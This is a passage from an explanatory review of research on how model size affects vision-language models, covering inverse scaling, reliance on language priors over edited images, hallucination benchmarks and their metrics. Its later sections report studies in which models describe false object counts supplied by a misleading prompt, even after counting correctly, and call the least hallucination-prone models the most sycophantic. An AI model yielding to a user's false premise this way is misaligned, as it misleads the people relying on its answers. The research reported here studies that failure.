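|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 95 | 40 | 38 | 17 |
| MME | 35 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| MMT-Bench | 87 | 22 | 49 | 16 |
| MMMU | 115 | 9 | 63 | 43 |
| ScienceQA | 17 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| MMBench | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| AI2D | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| MathVista | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

More than half of the remaining cases come from BLINK and MME, which mainly test perception. The AI2D row shows little about reasoning, because InternVL models account for most of it and nearly always replied with a single letter instead of following the instruction.

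Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when a model has recognised what is in the image but not when it has misread the image. They did not test this, but one of their examples fits. The task is to pick which of two marked points is on the darker surface. One point is on a beige wall and the other is on a dark grey sofa. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B places both points on the sofa and logically concludes that the colours are the same. The 32B model places both correctly and gets the right answer.

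The median lead fell both because larger models did better and because smaller models did worse. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.2 points on average and the smaller model's fell by 3.9. The smaller model got worse in 251 of the 375 cases. The larger model correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that it had previously got wrong and the smaller model had got right.

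Part of the change is probably regression to the mean. Saxena and colleagues chose these cases because the smaller model had done unusually well compared with the larger one. If that was partly luck, any new prompt that changes the models' less certain answers should make the smaller model do worse and the larger one better, whether or not the prompt helps them reason. Retesting a random sample of the other 10,059 comparisons would show how much step-by-step reasoning changes the gap between sizes without this selection.

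In 96 of the original 375 cases, the smaller model still does better with the step-by-step reasoning prompt. These 96 are stronger evidence than the original 375 because the smaller model did better under two different prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, 44 of the 96 have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and 18 remain significant after a correction for 375 tests.

### Losses without a change in size

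A model can also start to fail questions it used to get right without any change in its size. *Stable Curves, Unstable Items* tested five video models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, varying the number of frames they received from each video and the resolution. In the main comparison, four of the models answered four sets of multiple-choice questions, first from the question alone and then with 16, 32 and 64 frames.

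The study splits every change in accuracy into two parts:

change in accuracy = share of questions rescued − share of questions harmed.

A question is rescued if the model's answer goes from wrong to right, and harmed if it goes from right to wrong. When the researchers increased the number of frames for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 128 to 256, its accuracy on 786 questions about short videos fell only from 76.5% to 75.8%, because 18 rescued questions nearly offset 23 harmed ones.

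Across the four question sets, the four models answered between 12.5% and 25.5% of questions correctly at one setting but incorrectly at a setting with more frames. Using the best setting for each question would make accuracy 8.8 to 18.9 points higher than using the best single setting for all of them. Both ranges include some lucky guesses, because the lowest setting shows no video.

Much of this switching between right and wrong answers also occurs when the amount of visual input stays the same. Choosing 64 frames at random instead of at regular intervals barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, which was 74.1% with random frames and 73.9% with regular ones. But 19 answers went from wrong to right and 18 went from right to wrong, nearly as many changes as when the number of frames was doubled.

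Answers can flip between right and wrong even when the same model repeats the same test. When the researchers reran InternVL3-8B with 64 frames under the same standard settings, 36 of its 786 answers flipped, and its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.4%. That is a net gain of 14 correct answers, more than the five-question difference that Saxena and colleagues require for a case of inverse scaling. Repeating the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B tests, however, reproduced every answer exactly.

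These results show that harmed questions are common whenever something about a model's input changes, so finding some when comparing two model sizes isn't evidence that size caused them. The results don't show what happens when the number of parameters changes.

### Released models and controlled training

Saxena and colleagues ran an observational study, comparing models whose developers had chosen the size, data and training method. In a controlled study, researchers train the models themselves and try to change only the size. Endo and Yeung-Levy did this for backbones of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) covers a wider range, using comparable parts and one training recipe for models of 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned the models on more than 30 tasks and found that almost all the tasks benefited from more computation, whether it was used for a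 larger language model or higher image resolution.

The two kinds of study seem to give conflicting results on visual tasks. These tasks gained the most from a larger backbone in Endo and Yeung-Levy's experiment, but BLINK's visual tasks had the most reversals in Saxena and colleagues' comparison.

A model family's score can rise a lot overall and still fall at some steps up in size. InternVL3.5's overall accuracy on BLINK rises from 39.9% at 1B to 57.9% at 241B, a gain of 18 points. On AI2D, which uses school science diagrams, it gains 17 points. Yet in this family, the smaller model leads by five or more questions in 12.2% of BLINK comparisons and only 2.2% of AI2D comparisons.

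The studies also cover different model sizes. In 15 of the 16 cases that remain after the strict correction, the model that does worse is larger than any that Endo and Yeung-Levy trained.

Training data may be another reason. Endo and Yeung-Levy's models were all trained on the same data, which covered every tested task. Commercial developers may include few examples of tasks like Jigsaw, or vary the number by model size. If visual abilities consist of many separate skills, as Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest, performance on a task that depends on one skill could improve greatly when a model is large enough to learn it, and fall sharply when the training data has few examples of it. That would explain both findings, but no study has tested it.

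Even the controlled study doesn't fully isolate parameter count. Endo and Yeung-Levy report only one model per size, and they did not control the earlier text training of the Qwen3 backbones they started from. A 48% loss on grounding is far too large to be explained by a random seed, but if a larger model scored only a few points lower, the result would be hard to interpret.

Saxena and colleagues call for a study that trains VLMs of several sizes with one fully public recipe. To isolate the effect of parameter count, it would need several features that no study described here combines:

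- The researchers would train dense backbones from scratch on the same text, with sizes from about 1 billion to at least 30 billion parameters. They would attach the same frozen vision encoder to each.
- Every size would get the same image data and the same fine-tuning. The learning rate might need separate tuning for each size, because a value that suits a small model can hold back a large one.
- They would train each size with more than one seed. Zhong and colleagues found that two pretraining seeds per size were enough for their method to detect questions on which larger models did worse.
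- Before seeing any results, they would choose a few kinds of question to test, such as Jigsaw and multi-view reasoning, and write several hundred new examples of each. With a handful of planned tests instead of 10,434, a real gap would not need a p-value of 1 in 13,000 to count.

If the larger models still did worse on Jigsaw, parameter count would be the likely cause. If the reversal disappeared, the researchers could add back one difference at a time, starting with the training data, to find what causes it in released models. Training 30-billion-parameter models several times is expensive. A cheaper version could start with Molmo 2's 4B and 8B models, which have the same encoder design and a gap of about 21 points on Jigsaw.

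## Do larger models trust what they expect over what the image shows?

A larger language backbone usually encodes more facts about the world, such as how many legs a dog has, and these can cause errors when an image contradicts them. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, larger text-only models more often completed a proverb in its familiar form when the prompt asked for a different ending. A VLM might similarly follow its language prior, the answer its training text makes most likely, instead of the image.

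To test whether a model relies on its expectations or on the image, researchers use counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed, such as a dog with five legs or a blue strawberry. If a model is asked how many legs the five-legged dog has, "four" suggests that it relied on its expectations, and "five" that it relied on the image. Ordinary photographs can't show this difference because the expected answer is also correct. A model that answers "four" about a normal dog may have counted the legs or may only have recognised a dog.

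Following the prior is often sensible, since almost every dog has four legs and images can be unclear. Probability theory combines the two sources like this:

odds of five legs against four = prior odds × strength of the visual evidence.

Suppose five-legged dogs are 10,000 times rarer in photographs than four-legged ones. If the evidence a model extracts from an image is 1,000 times more likely for a five-legged dog than for a four-legged one, the odds are still ten to one in favour of four legs. If the evidence is 100,000 times more likely, the odds become ten to one in favour of five. VLMs don't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why size could help or hurt, since a larger backbone may hold a stronger prior and may also extract stronger evidence from the same image.

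### Counting on edited images

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images to test this. They had an image generator draw a familiar subject with its usual number of parts, then change how many it had of one part, so that a rabbit has four ears or a car has six wheels. They checked every pair by hand. The models chose among four numbers, which always included the true count and the usual one.

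16 VLMs averaged 91.6% on the original images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are majority votes among 25 screened participants, so one person working alone would probably make a few more mistakes. A high score on the originals is a poor guide to performance on the edited images. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the originals, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right.

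Most of the errors match the prior. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited images and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, it would have made up 33%. When the models had to supply the number themselves instead of choosing from options, the usual count still made up about 74% of their errors.

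The models also gave the usual count more often when the edit removed parts, such as one of a cat's four legs, than when it added parts, such as an extra tail (64–67% of the time versus 22–36%). A missing part is probably weaker visual evidence against the prior than an extra one, because it leaves only a gap.

Poor counting may lead to some of these errors. Accuracy on the edited images fell from 69% with two of the parts to 20% with seven or more. Accuracy didn't fall this way on the original images, but a model doesn't need to count to answer those correctly. A model that can't reliably count seven legs may fall back on the usual number, which is a reasonable guess for an ordinary photograph.

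Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the prior. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So the models seem to recognise the subject in the picture and then recall its usual count. Warning them that some images were altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. That is still far below the accuracy of people who had no warning.

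The test includes four model series with three sizes each. In Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, larger models were more accurate on the edited images and gave the usual count less often. In Gemma 3, tested at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, larger models were less accurate and gave the usual count more often. These Gemma 3 models share the same frozen vision encoder, so a worse encoder can't explain the drop in accuracy.

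The strongest open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 64.6% on the edited images. Alzahrani and colleagues note that the two closed models they tested, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse despite presumably being larger. This is weak evidence about scale, because the developers of the closed models don't publish the models' sizes.

### Studies that disagree about size

*Bigger Is Not Better* (Grob, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an interpretability workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, directly claims that size makes the problem worse. Across six model families and three tests with counterfactual images, it found that larger models relied increasingly on language priors over visual evidence, which it calls an inverse scaling trend.

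Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found nearly the opposite. They tested ten VLMs, including three families in two sizes, on pictures of recoloured objects such as a blue banana. The pictures come from a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built for *Pixels Versus Priors*. A VLM gives every possible next token a score, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues checked whether "blue" ended up with a higher score than "yellow". The table shows how often the visible colour came out ahead of the usual one:

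| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 58% (8B) | 87% (26B) |
| Qwen2-VL | 75% (7B) | 96% (72B) |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 91% (7B) | 91% (13B) |

They also applied the model's final scoring step to its earlier layers (the logit lens) to see which answer was ahead at each stage. In InternVL2, the visible colour took the lead 66% of the way through the layers in the smaller model and 37% of the way through in the larger one. The lead also came earlier in the larger Qwen2-VL model, at 57% rather than 71%. In the larger LLaVA-v1.5 model it came later, at 52% rather than 42%, so the lead doesn't always come earlier in larger models.

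The gains in the table may be exaggerated. In a later experiment in the same paper, InternVL2-8B gave the visible colour for 83.6% of 293 images from the same dataset and Qwen2-VL-7B for 88.4%, compared with 58% and 75% in the table. Comparing two token scores therefore seems to understate how often the small models answer correctly. The researchers didn't run the later experiment on the large models.

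The researchers also asked the models which of two objects was bigger in images that reversed the usual sizes. As the models got larger, InternVL2 went from 76% to 74% and LLaVA-v1.5 from 75% to 81%. But when asked which object was smaller, the models gave answers that agreed with their earlier ones only about half the time. The models may have been reacting to the word "bigger" more than to the picture, so it is hard to draw conclusions from these results.

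A larger model can also rely more on its prior and still make fewer errors. Here are two invented models answering 100 questions about edited images:

| | Correct | Usual count | Other wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Larger model | 55 | 35 | 10 |

The larger model makes 15 fewer errors but gives the usual count ten more times, because it rarely gives any other wrong number. Size therefore appears to help when we measure accuracy and to hurt when we measure how often answers follow the prior. This difference in measures can't explain the whole disagreement, because in three of the four series in *CounterCount* the larger models were more accurate and also gave the usual count less often. The effect of size probably depends on the model family and on the feature that the edit changes.

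*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also sorts answers into correct, prior-following and other. It tests whether models do better when shown the original image next to the edited one. Accuracy often rose and prior-following answers became rarer when the change was easy to compare, as with counts and layouts. The main exception was questions about whether an object was present, where showing the original may have prompted the expected answer.

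### Is the evidence lost, or overruled?

If a VLM says that a blue banana is yellow, the colour may never have reached the backbone in usable form, or it may have been overridden there by the model's expectation that bananas are yellow. Grob and colleagues and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues both argue for the second explanation, which they call an arbitration failure. If they are right, a better way of choosing between the image and the model's expectations might help more than extra parameters.

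Much of the evidence comes from linear probing. At each layer, the backbone represents every token as a vector *h*. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that, say, blue objects get high scores and other objects get low ones. The model's own weights don't change. If the probe works on images it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain the colour in a simple form.

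Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that probes could identify the visible colour in early layers of every model they tested. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probability that a probe scored a random example with the right colour higher than one without it was above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. By the middle layers, it was above 0.99. The probes were about equally confident whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

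A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers trained the probe with the right answers, and later layers may not extract the information from the vectors in the same way. Colour is also an easier test than the number of legs on an animal, because colour covers most of the object.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried that harder test differently. Their three small models, of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, all scored near zero on counting the legs of altered animals. The images came from *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how knowledge of familiar subjects interferes with counting and identification. Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw a picture from the vectors at the image tokens in the backbone's last layer. The training data contained only real photographs,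 so the generator had not been trained to draw animals with the wrong number of legs.

People who looked at the redrawn animals found that they kept the altered number of legs in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases, which is strong evidence that the vectors preserve the count. But the generator, like a probe, had special training for its task. A backbone might hold enough detail to redraw five legs without being able to count them.

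Activation patching tests which of a model's internal vectors affect its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some of the vectors from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine models on images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, then copied in the vectors from the ordinary version of each image. This changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only the vectors at the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, and the full effect in the three larger ones. Copying those at the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

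This confirms that the image tokens encode the colour that decides the answer, but it doesn't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when those tokens encode blue. Replacing every image vector with one from a yellow banana is close to showing the model a yellow banana, so the changed answer is unsurprising. A more direct test would start with the images that the model got wrong and find the smallest internal change that makes it answer "blue".

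Another part of their case is weaker. Across seven models, the visible colour's average lead over the usual one at the last layer predicted the success rate (correlation 0.847), while the strength of the colour signal earlier in the model did not. But they counted an answer as a success when the visible colour was ahead at the last layer, so a model with a larger average lead will almost automatically have more successes.

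Alzahrani and colleagues tried to help models use information they already had. Attention weights control how much one token draws on another. When the models answered correctly, they gave more attention to the parts being counted. Increasing that attention raised accuracy on the edited images by an average of 3.3 points. This is a best case, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one.

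A gain of that size is consistent with arbitration failure but does not explain most of the errors. Endo and Yeung-Levy found that smaller backbones got less out of similar visual input, so image tokens can contain information that a given backbone cannot extract. This suggests why the two explanations are hard to separate, since it is partly a matter of definition whether such a model failed to see the information or failed to use what it saw.

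### When the image wins and shouldn't

A VLM can also follow the image too closely. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed pictures of recoloured objects to three models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about objects of that kind in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). The right answer to the second question is red even if the strawberry in the picture is blue.

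| Model | "This", original image | "This", recoloured image | "Most", original image | "Most", recoloured image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

Changing the colour lowered scores by at most about four points when the question was about the object in the picture. Many of the remaining errors were disagreements about shade, such as gold versus orange. The recoloured image lowered scores far more when the question was about strawberries in general. Colour therefore differs greatly from counting, where edited images lowered the scores of the models in *CounterCount* by 42 points on average.

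Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, repeated the comparison with models of different sizes. Asked for the visible colour, all five of their models were right at least 86% of the time. Asked what colour the object usually is, while looking at a recoloured one, they did much worse:

| Model | Usual colour, recoloured image |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% |
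| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% |

In both families with two sizes, the larger model was better at ignoring the image. The PaliGemma 2 result is better evidence of an effect of size, because its models share one training recipe. But size is not the only factor, since Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT differ by 34 points at 7 billion parameters.

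These gains could come from a stronger prior or from a better understanding of what the question asks. A stronger prior alone should make a model worse at reporting the visible colour, but the larger models still reported it well. So for colours, at least up to 10 billion parameters, larger models seem better at using either the image or their prior knowledge, depending on which the question calls for.

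Lietzow and colleagues then searched the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, for those that make it answer from stored knowledge. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads mattered most. Switching these off changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. They conclude that a VLM follows the image by default and needs these heads to override the image with stored knowledge.

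The researchers drew that conclusion only from images for which a model had answered both questions correctly. This excludes every case where the model gave the usual colour when asked for the visible one, which is the failure that Grob and colleagues and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues set out to explain. When Lietzow and colleagues repeated the test on more varied scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, switching off the heads changed 38–59% of the answers from knowledge and 4–14% of the others. The repeat used only 17 to 33 images per model.

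The studies also differ on whether prior knowledge or the image comes first inside the model. Grob and colleagues report that the prior becomes established in the early layers, before the image has much influence. Golovanevsky and colleagues likewise found that predictions start with the prior and move towards what the image shows. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that visual information appears first and prior knowledge later. However, they compared two questions about the same image and changed only the last token's vectors, so they may have been tracking when the model identifies which source the question is about.

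Li and colleagues show that a single model can wrongly favour its prior in one case and the image in another. When told to consider only the image, one model said that a horse with an abnormal number of legs had four. When told to ignore the image and give the colour of a watermelon's rind, it answered "red" because the picture showed a red one.

Li and colleagues therefore propose that the problem is unreliable control over which source the model uses. To measure this control, they gave a model credit only when it answered a question correctly under both instructions. They also replaced some images with sentences that made the same false claims. Models were much better at following or ignoring the sentences than the images, and this gap widened with model size. Larger models may thus improve more at handling contradictory text than at handling contradictory images. The next section covers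 a separate problem, questions whose wording contradicts the image.

### Misleading surroundings

Expectations can also come from which things usually appear together in pictures. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 contrastive models like CLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models can't write answers, so the study shows what happens when the image and caption encoders grow.

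The researchers used three tests:

- ImageNet measures ordinary object recognition.
- CelebA asks whether a person in a photograph has blonde hair. Blonde men are rare in the data, so a model that associates blonde hair with women will miss them.
- UrbanCars asks whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The images place cars in both kinds of setting, so a pickup may stand on a city street beside a traffic light.

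For CelebA and UrbanCars, they recorded each model's accuracy on the group of images where it was lowest. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, where 1 means a higher value always goes with a better score and 0 means no relationship. The last row gives the average change, in percentage points, between models that differ only in size.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
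| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with size alone | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models are better at ordinary recognition, but size has almost no relationship with accuracy on the worst of the eight UrbanCars groups. This accuracy is a noisy measure, which would weaken any correlation, but noise can't be the whole explanation because the amount of training data still correlates with the same scores at 0.41.

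The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that larger models do worse. It comes from 26 comparisons, many of which share a model, and the individual changes range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. In one SigLIP2 series, accuracy on the worst group, where guessing would score 50%, fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. In a series of CLIP models, it fell from 72.8% to 48.8% and then rose to 78.4% at the largest size.

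In UrbanCars images where the background and the nearby object both suited the car, model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52. When both were misleading, the correlation was 0.16. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy almost equally in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right. Caption wording also affects the overall correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy, which rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when 80 caption templates replaced the original ones but remained well below the 0.68 for ImageNet.

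## Do larger models invent less and resist misleading questions better?

A VLM may hallucinate a traffic light in a street scene that has none, and a user can prompt this error by asking what colour the light is. Larger models invent less in some families, but there is little evidence that size itself is the reason. Size also doesn't reliably make models better at rejecting misleading questions.

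### How researchers count inventions

CHAIR is a measure that compares the objects in a model's captions with a list of what the image contains. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas for its two scores. Treating each caption as one sentence, they are:

CHAIR_S = captions with an invented object / all captions

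CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

Suppose a photo shows a table, a cup and a plate, and a model captions it twice. The first caption, "A cup on a table", mentions two objects, and both are in the photo. The second, "A table with a cup, a plate, a spoon and a vase", mentions five, but the spoon and the vase are invented. One of the two captions contains an invented object, so CHAIR_S is 50%. Two of the seven objects mentioned are invented, so CHAIR_I is 29%. The longer caption contains both invented objects, but it is also the only one that mentions the plate.

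Longer captions raise CHAIR_S even if a model's error rate per object stays the same. If each object mentioned has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with fifteen has a 54% chance. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the captions mention, so that short captions don't have an unfair advantage. With captions of up to 140 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR_S of 47.8%, a CHAIR_I of 13.0% and a recall of 78.9%. *ONLY* (2025) used limits of 64 and 128 tokens, and other papers allow 512, so CHAIR scores from different papers are often not comparable.

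POPE avoids the problem of length by asking yes/no questions. *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the questions follow a fixed template, such as "Is there a dog in the image?". Half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects come in three sets: random objects, objects that are common in the dataset, and objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last set is the hardest, because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will tend to answer "yes".

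POPE accuracy counts two kinds of error: inventing an object that is absent and denying one that is present. *NoLan* (2026) reports that on the random set, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 83.3%, a precision of 92.1% (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) and a recall of 72.8%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore denied about 14 objects that were present and invented about 3. A model could become much more accurate on this test by denying fewer present objects, without inventing fewer absent ones.

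### Results by size

*NoLan* concludes that larger models don't significantly reduce object hallucination. It tested two older families on the random set, and its precision and recall figures make it possible to separate the two errors:

| Model | Accuracy | Says "yes" to an absent object | Says "no" to a present object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.3% | 6.2% | 27.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.3% | 6.9% | 26.5% |
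| InstructBLIP-7B | 80.7% | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 82.4% | 11.5% | 23.8% |

In LLaVA-1.5, size made almost no difference. The larger InstructBLIP model invented about a third fewer objects than the smaller one, but its accuracy was less than two points higher because it also missed more objects that were present. It may just be less likely to answer "yes" in general.

Even small newer models score high on POPE, so the benchmark can show little effect of size. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises only from 89.9 at 1B to 90.8 at 78B in the InternVL2.5 family.

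The same family improves much more on HallusionBench, from 39.0 to 57.4. The test consists of yes/no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and edited images. *HallusionBench* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, found that hallucination fell noticeably as backbones grew from 0.8 to 13 billion parameters. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that scores in the next InternVL generation rise from 41.4 at 1B to 57.1 at 38B and 59.1 at 78B.

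These gains of about 18 points are the best evidence here that larger models hallucinate less. However, many HallusionBench questions require reasoning or reading a chart, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model invents less. The largest InternVL models also have a much larger vision encoder than the small ones, so the larger language backbone may not explain the whole gain.

### How much is due to the language model?

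*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of the language model, the visual input and the training that connects them. It introduces a benchmark, CoSimUE, which pairs photographs with edited versions. A yes/no question such as "Is there a seagull in the image?" has opposite answers for the two images in a pair, and a model scores only if it gets both right. Random guessing would score 25%, and always saying "yes" would score zero.

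Some edits test whether a model reports objects that usually appear together (co-occurrence). Others make small visual changes to test whether it confuses things that look alike (similarity). Another 100 questions can't be answered from the image, such as what a car's owner is named. Six language models rated how much uncertainty each reply expressed, and their ratings add up to a score of at most 100.

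He et al. compared a smaller and a larger backbone in each of three models. The last row below combines results from elsewhere in their paper and is not part of their size comparison.

| Model and backbone | Co-occurrence | Similarity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B → 13B | 61.0 → 62.4 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 56.6 → 60.0 |
| BLIP2, Flan-T5 XL → XXL | 30.9 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 31.0 | 4.7 → 9.0 |
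| InstructBLIP, Flan-T5 XL → XXL | 9.2 → 24.0 | 27.5 → 39.1 | 8.2 → 11.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B → 13B | 34.9 → 28.9 | 47.7 → 35.6 | 11.8 → 15.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that a larger language model helps only a little, mainly with co-occurrence, but even this overstates their results. The percentages imply about 338 co-occurrence pairs, so LLaVA-1.6's gain of 1.5 points is five pairs. InstructBLIP gains far more, but only by rising from well below chance on co-occurrence to about chance. In LLaVA-1.5, the larger model does worse on both kinds of pair. The only consistent gain is that larger models express slightly more uncertainty about unanswerable questions.

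Changes other than size had much larger effects. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, upgrading from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6, which has higher image resolution and better training data, raised the co-occurrence score by 26 points, the similarity score by 24 and the uncertainty score by 45. Moving from there to the 13B version of LLaVA-1.6 brought the total co-occurrence gain to 27.5 points, so size accounts for about 5% of it. The larger size did not raise the similarity score.

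This comparison covers only a doubling in size, and the models are old by current standards. It doesn't rule out a larger effect between 1 and 78 billion parameters, the range over which InternVL improved on HallusionBench. But it shows that a newer model can hallucinate less for reasons other than its size.

### Helpful answers and truthful ones

Yes/no questions don't test how a model answers freely. A longer answer may contain more of what the user wants to know but also more false claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2025), Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues measured both with a benchmark called PROVE. It has 10,600 questions about images with unusually detailed human-written captions, which average 136 words.

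PROVE splits each answer into small claims. The answer "There are four labradoodle puppies" contains the claims that there are puppies, that there are four of them and that they are labradoodles. Helpfulness is the share of the reference answer that the model's claims cover. Truthfulness is the share of the model's claims that match either the detailed caption or, according to another vision model, the image itself.

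| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 52.2 | 83.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.9 | 84.6 |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.9 | 87.3 |

Helpfulness rises with size in both families, but truthfulness doesn't. InternVL2-26B is the most helpful model in the table and the least truthful. Across twelve models in Prabhu and colleagues' results, however, helpfulness barely predicted truthfulness, with a correlation of about 0.1. They describe a trade-off in which more helpful models often hallucinate more, but a general trade-off would make the correlation clearly negative. A model can be both helpful and truthful. GPT-4o was the most helpful of the twelve and still more truthful than all three InternVL2 models.

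The truthfulness score is also imprecise. It overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average, and its correlation with human ratings is 0.57, compared with 0.81 for helpfulness. One question is about the colour of some grey bricks. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that they were white and scored 86.4 for truthfulness. GPT-4o answered that they were painted white but that worn patches showed the original grey, and scored 77.9. The metric can give a higher score to a short wrong answer than to a longer one that contains the right colour. Differences of one or two points between model sizes are too small to interpret.

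### Failing to see, or seeing and complying

A model that rarely invents things may still give way to a misleading question. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six VLMs on three sets of medical questions and found that the models least prone to hallucination were the most sycophantic, meaning they gave way most to the user.

Suppose a user asks a model to describe the four waterlilies in a picture that shows three. If the model describes four, it may have miscounted, or it may have been able to count three but followed the prompt anyway. Better vision would fix a miscount but not the tendency to follow the prompt. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to first ask the model how many waterlilies the picture shows.

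In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave misleading prompts to three models of about 7 billion parameters. They first asked each model how many objects were in each image and kept only the images it counted correctly. Then they asked it to describe one to five more objects than the image contained.

With two to four objects in the image, the models accepted the prompt's false number in about 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was one too high. With more than four objects, they accepted it in up to 80–90% of cases. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models had correctly counted the objects in these same images, so they were following the prompt even though they could find the right number.

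The two failures aren't entirely separate, though. When there were five or more objects, the models gave the right count a lower probability even on the neutral question. A model may be easier to mislead about seven cats, which it can barely count, than about three, which it counts with confidence.

Rudman and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the information specific to that prompt, and checked whether the model switched to the true count. Disabling three heads in Qwen2-VL, or ten in each of the other two models, had a large effect:

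| Response to a false number | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Repeats it, after | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true count, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true count, after | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. With the targeted heads disabled, the models could still count when asked directly, so those heads mainly copy information from the prompt. Disabling them also made the models less likely to accept a false colour, such as a purple banana.

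Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same language model, Qwen2, but different vision encoders. Five of the ten most influential heads are the same in both. This suggests that the copying comes mostly from the language model and survives its training on images. The study doesn't show whether larger language models copy more or less, because it tested only one size.

A larger model can accept more of the false premises it detects simply because it detects more of them, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean it is more sycophantic. Suppose a small model detects 40 of 100 false premises and accepts 20 of those, while a larger one detects 90 and accepts 36. The larger model accepts a smaller share of the premises it detects (40% instead of 50%). If both models also accept every premise they fail to detect, the larger one accepts 46 in total and the smaller one 80.

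### Questions with no good option

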